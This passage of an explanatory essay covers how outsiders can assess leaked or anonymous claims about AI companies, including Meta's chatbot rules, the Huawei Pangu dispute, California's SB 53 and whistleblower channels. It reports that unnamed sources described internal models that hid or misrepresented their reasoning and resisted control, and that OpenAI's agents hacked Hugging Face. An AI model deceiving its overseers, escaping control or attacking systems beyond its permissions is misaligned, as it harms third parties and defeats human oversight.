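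Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. The document was also reliable in the archivist's sense, because the people who set the company's rules had approved them.

The document was strong evidence of what Meta allowed, but it could not show how often chatbots had such conversations with children. Establishing that would require chat logs or careful tests of the public chatbots.

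Officials acted quickly on the report. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. Senator Markey's office wrote to Meta that the company had not revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public. According to Horwitz's article, Meta removed the passages earlier, after receiving questions but before publication. The difference hardly affects the accusation, but anyone relying on a confirmed document should quote the original report rather than a later letter about it.

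### A letter and a comparison of weights

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model began when the company published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. A group or person called HonestAGI then posted a paper on GitHub arguing that Huawei had adapted the model from Qwen-2.5 14B, made by its competitor Alibaba, rather than training it from scratch. In July an anonymous letter, supposedly from a member of the Pangu team, made similar accusations.

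The paper compared the two models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model is a stack of layers, each with attention weights that help it work out how the words in a passage relate to one another. HonestAGI measured how widely these weights varied in each layer and treated the resulting pattern as a fingerprint, expecting further training to change individual weights but leave much of the pattern in place. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the two models' patterns were very similar.

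Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that it had trained the model from scratch on its own chips. *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the lab acknowledged using some code from other open-source models but said it had followed the licences. Reusing code is common and differs from copying weights, so that acknowledgement does not support the accusation.

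The similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models look alike. Suppose 95% of copied models would match their originals this closely. If 20% of unrelated pairs with similar designs also did, the match would be about five times as likely if Huawei had copied the model as if it had not. If only 1% of unrelated pairs did, it would be 95 times as likely. A convincing analysis would test the method on many pairs whose history is known, including models that different companies trained separately with similar designs.

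HonestAGI's paper later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives. Both companies have published their weights, so anyone with enough skill can repeat the comparison, and neither the deletion nor the anonymity matters much to the technical question. The letter is harder to check, because a reader who doesn't know the writer can't tell whether they worked on Pangu, and someone who had read the paper could have invented an inside story to fit it. The letter counts as independent evidence only if it contains checkable facts that were not in the paper. Huawei holds the training logs that could settle the matter.

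### More than two dozen unnamed sources

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning.

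The Axios story relied on people's accounts rather than leaked documents. That avoids the problem of forged files, but readers have to trust that Axios knows who its sources are and what they were in a position to see. Two dozen sources are good evidence that the worry exists, but weaker evidence that the models are uncontrollable, because people who attend the same meetings and read the same internal reports can share a mistake. Their accounts also can't show what most employees think.

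In the statements Mills quotes, neither company disputed the main point. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even at a cost. Mills also quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who had written publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. These statements make the reported worry more credible, but they don't confirm what happened in any particular test.

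The story changed slightly when others repeated it. Mills wrote of "sources", some of them outside the companies. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) described them as "more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees", and elsewhere as 24 sources. A reader who saw only the later version would think there were more insiders, and a more exact count, than Axios had reported.

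| Case | Main evidence | What outsiders could check | What it supports best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | One internal document | Meta's confirmation, and how its public chatbots behaved | Meta's written rules allowed the conversations |
| Pangu | An anonymous letter and a comparison of weights | The published weights of both models | The models are similar in one measurable way |
| Axios | More than two dozen unnamed sources | The companies' public statements | People with inside knowledge are seriously worried |

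### Which claims outsiders can test

Much of the evidence inside an AI company is plain text. A test log may be a few hundred lines of prompts, answers and scores, with no signature or letterhead, and a chatbot can imitate one in seconds. But outsiders can sometimes test an accusation about a public AI model on the model itself, whereas they usually can't test one about a bank's accounts without the bank's records.

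Suppose the invented memo reported that a released model had given dangerous instructions in 30 of 100 attempts. A specialist with the exact prompts, settings and model version could repeat the test. One attempt is not enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the true failure rate were 30%, 100 new attempts would produce between 21 and 39 failures about 95% of the time. A specialist who got only two would have good reason to doubt either that the memo was accurate or that the two tests were run under the same conditions.

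A low result might still have an innocent explanation. The company may have improved the model since the memo, or added a filter that blocks dangerous answers before users see them. It may also have run the original test on an earlier version, as the sources in the OpenAI case alleged.

Reproducing the failure mainly supports the claim about the model. It is weaker evidence that the memo is authentic, because a forger could find the same weakness in the public model and write a memo about it. It also cannot show that managers knew of the failure or removed it from a report.

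The recipient also has to protect the source during the test. A specialist can write new prompts that test the same weakness instead of entering the leaked ones into the company's chatbot, though the results will be less comparable. If the company has published the model's weights, the specialist can run the leaked prompts offline, where the company won't see them.

Published weights also let outsiders check some claims about benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare models. AIWI summarises reports that Meta submitted a specially optimised version of Llama 4 for testing instead of the public version. Anyone could run the public version on the same benchmark and compare the scores. A lower score would support the claim that the versions differed, but evidence of Meta's reasons would be in its internal records.

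None of this works for a model the company keeps to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model Anthropic used heavily for coding and other work but did not plan to release. Outsiders can't run such a model or inspect its weights. If an employee said it had failed a safety test, checking the claim would require company records or permission for an outsider to test the model.

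### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA* (2026). Its main duties apply to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

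The company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Removing a failed test without saying so is therefore riskier than openly redacting it. But a summary does not have to list every test, and replacing a faulty run with a valid one could be proper.

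The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes many safety failures, such as a failed test for political bias. The risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

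LawAI explains that any employee can be protected for reporting a violation of SB 53. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken the law, but it is unclear exactly who belongs to that group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although AI companies often use them to test models. The outside reviewer in the invented case would therefore risk more than an employee by speaking. In the European Union, the Directive can protect contractors, and a confidentiality agreement cannot remove that protection.

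Large developers must also let those responsible employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must give them monthly updates. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure internal channel and the requirement that companies tell employees about their rights. LawAI warns that companies could probably work out who used the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying. An employee who fears the people running the channel may do better to start with a lawyer and an outside authority.

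Only the Attorney General can sue for a violation of the reporting rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A lawsuit would let the state demand internal records, and California law separately lets the Attorney General subpoena records during an investigation. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internally used models, but SB 53 doesn't expressly let it demand the underlying records. LawAI adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger if nobody has broken the law.

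SB 53's incident-reporting rules proved narrow in their first big test. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Nobody outside the state government yet knows how many employees have used the whistleblower rules, because the Attorney General's first annual summary is not due until 2027.

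New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer California laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires a company to undergo an audit. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether to require independent verification and place auditors inside companies. Such auditors could see test results without waiting for someone to leak them.

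### Brussels and Washington

In November 2025 the European Commission opened a channel that lets people report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act to the Commission's AI Office, anonymously if they wish. Since August 2026 the EU Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about the AI Act, and people who report to an EU body get the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

The European Commission's AI Office is the best recipient for many claims about general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the models' providers, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. These powers mostly cover models that companies have put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

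The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, serious dangers to the public, or security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill would mainly protect the person reporting, and a regulator would still need separate authority to demand the test logs.

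LawAI found that no federal agency had established authority over the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53. The SEC can subpoena records if a company may have misled investors, a power that is more useful now that Anthropic is a public company.

| Recipient | Can it compel internal records? |
|---|---|
| Journalist | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 gives it no express power to |
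| California's Attorney General | Yes, when investigating or suing over a possible violation |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for general-purpose models that the AI Act covers |
| SEC | Yes, if the matter concerns securities law |

An office with the power to demand records may not use it, or may not understand what it receives. LawAI recommends that California's agencies get access to specialists who can evaluate AI risks. A whistleblower can help by naming the records to request, since a general demand for "safety documents" might produce thousands of files and omit the relevant one.

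### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some test results secret. A report on how a model failed may contain instructions for making it fail again. Results from testing a model on biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and details of a security weakness could help a thief steal the model. Competitors could also learn from the results how a company trains its models. California's lawmakers accepted several of these reasons when they allowed redactions. The Directive forbids authorities from using trade secrets for anything beyond proper follow-up.

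Companies can also argue that leaks make honest work harder. Engineers need to be able to write "this looks terrible" about an early result without worrying that a newspaper will quote the remark after they have fixed the problem. If every failed test could become a scandal, managers might order fewer tests or keep fewer records, which would make later investigations harder.

These arguments are strong against publishing raw logs, prompts or model weights, but much weaker against showing them to a regulator with a duty to protect them. They also don't justify a misleading public report, because a company can say that it has withheld a result without revealing the details. A recipient can respect the legitimate part of these arguments by publishing that a test failed and leaving out anything that would help someone exploit the failure.

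### The referral

Suppose the invented company is a large developer in California, and the removed test measured whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The sender talks to an independent lawyer before answering the recipient. The lawyer explains that the sender doesn't have to prove the memo is authentic, but needs to be able to say why they believed it. The sender had opened the memo in the company's document system, where it appeared under the manager's name, and had seen the ticket it mentions.

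The lawyer also finds that the sender exported the memo against company policy, and that SB 53 may not protect the sender for sharing it if the recipient is a journalist. A report to the Attorney General would be more likely to be protected, but it would not undo what the sender has already done. The lawyer advises the sender not to open the ticket again or collect anything else.

The sender agrees to the referral, and the lawyer submits the report without naming them, because LawAI found that the state's outside channels don't guarantee confidentiality. The report separates what the sender saw from what they inferred. It lists the test logs, the ticket's history, the earlier draft and the reviewer's copy, with dates where the sender knows them. It also gives the company's most likely innocent explanation, that engineers repeated a faulty test, and identifies the records that would confirm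 it. The Attorney General's office acknowledges the report but does not say whether it will investigate.
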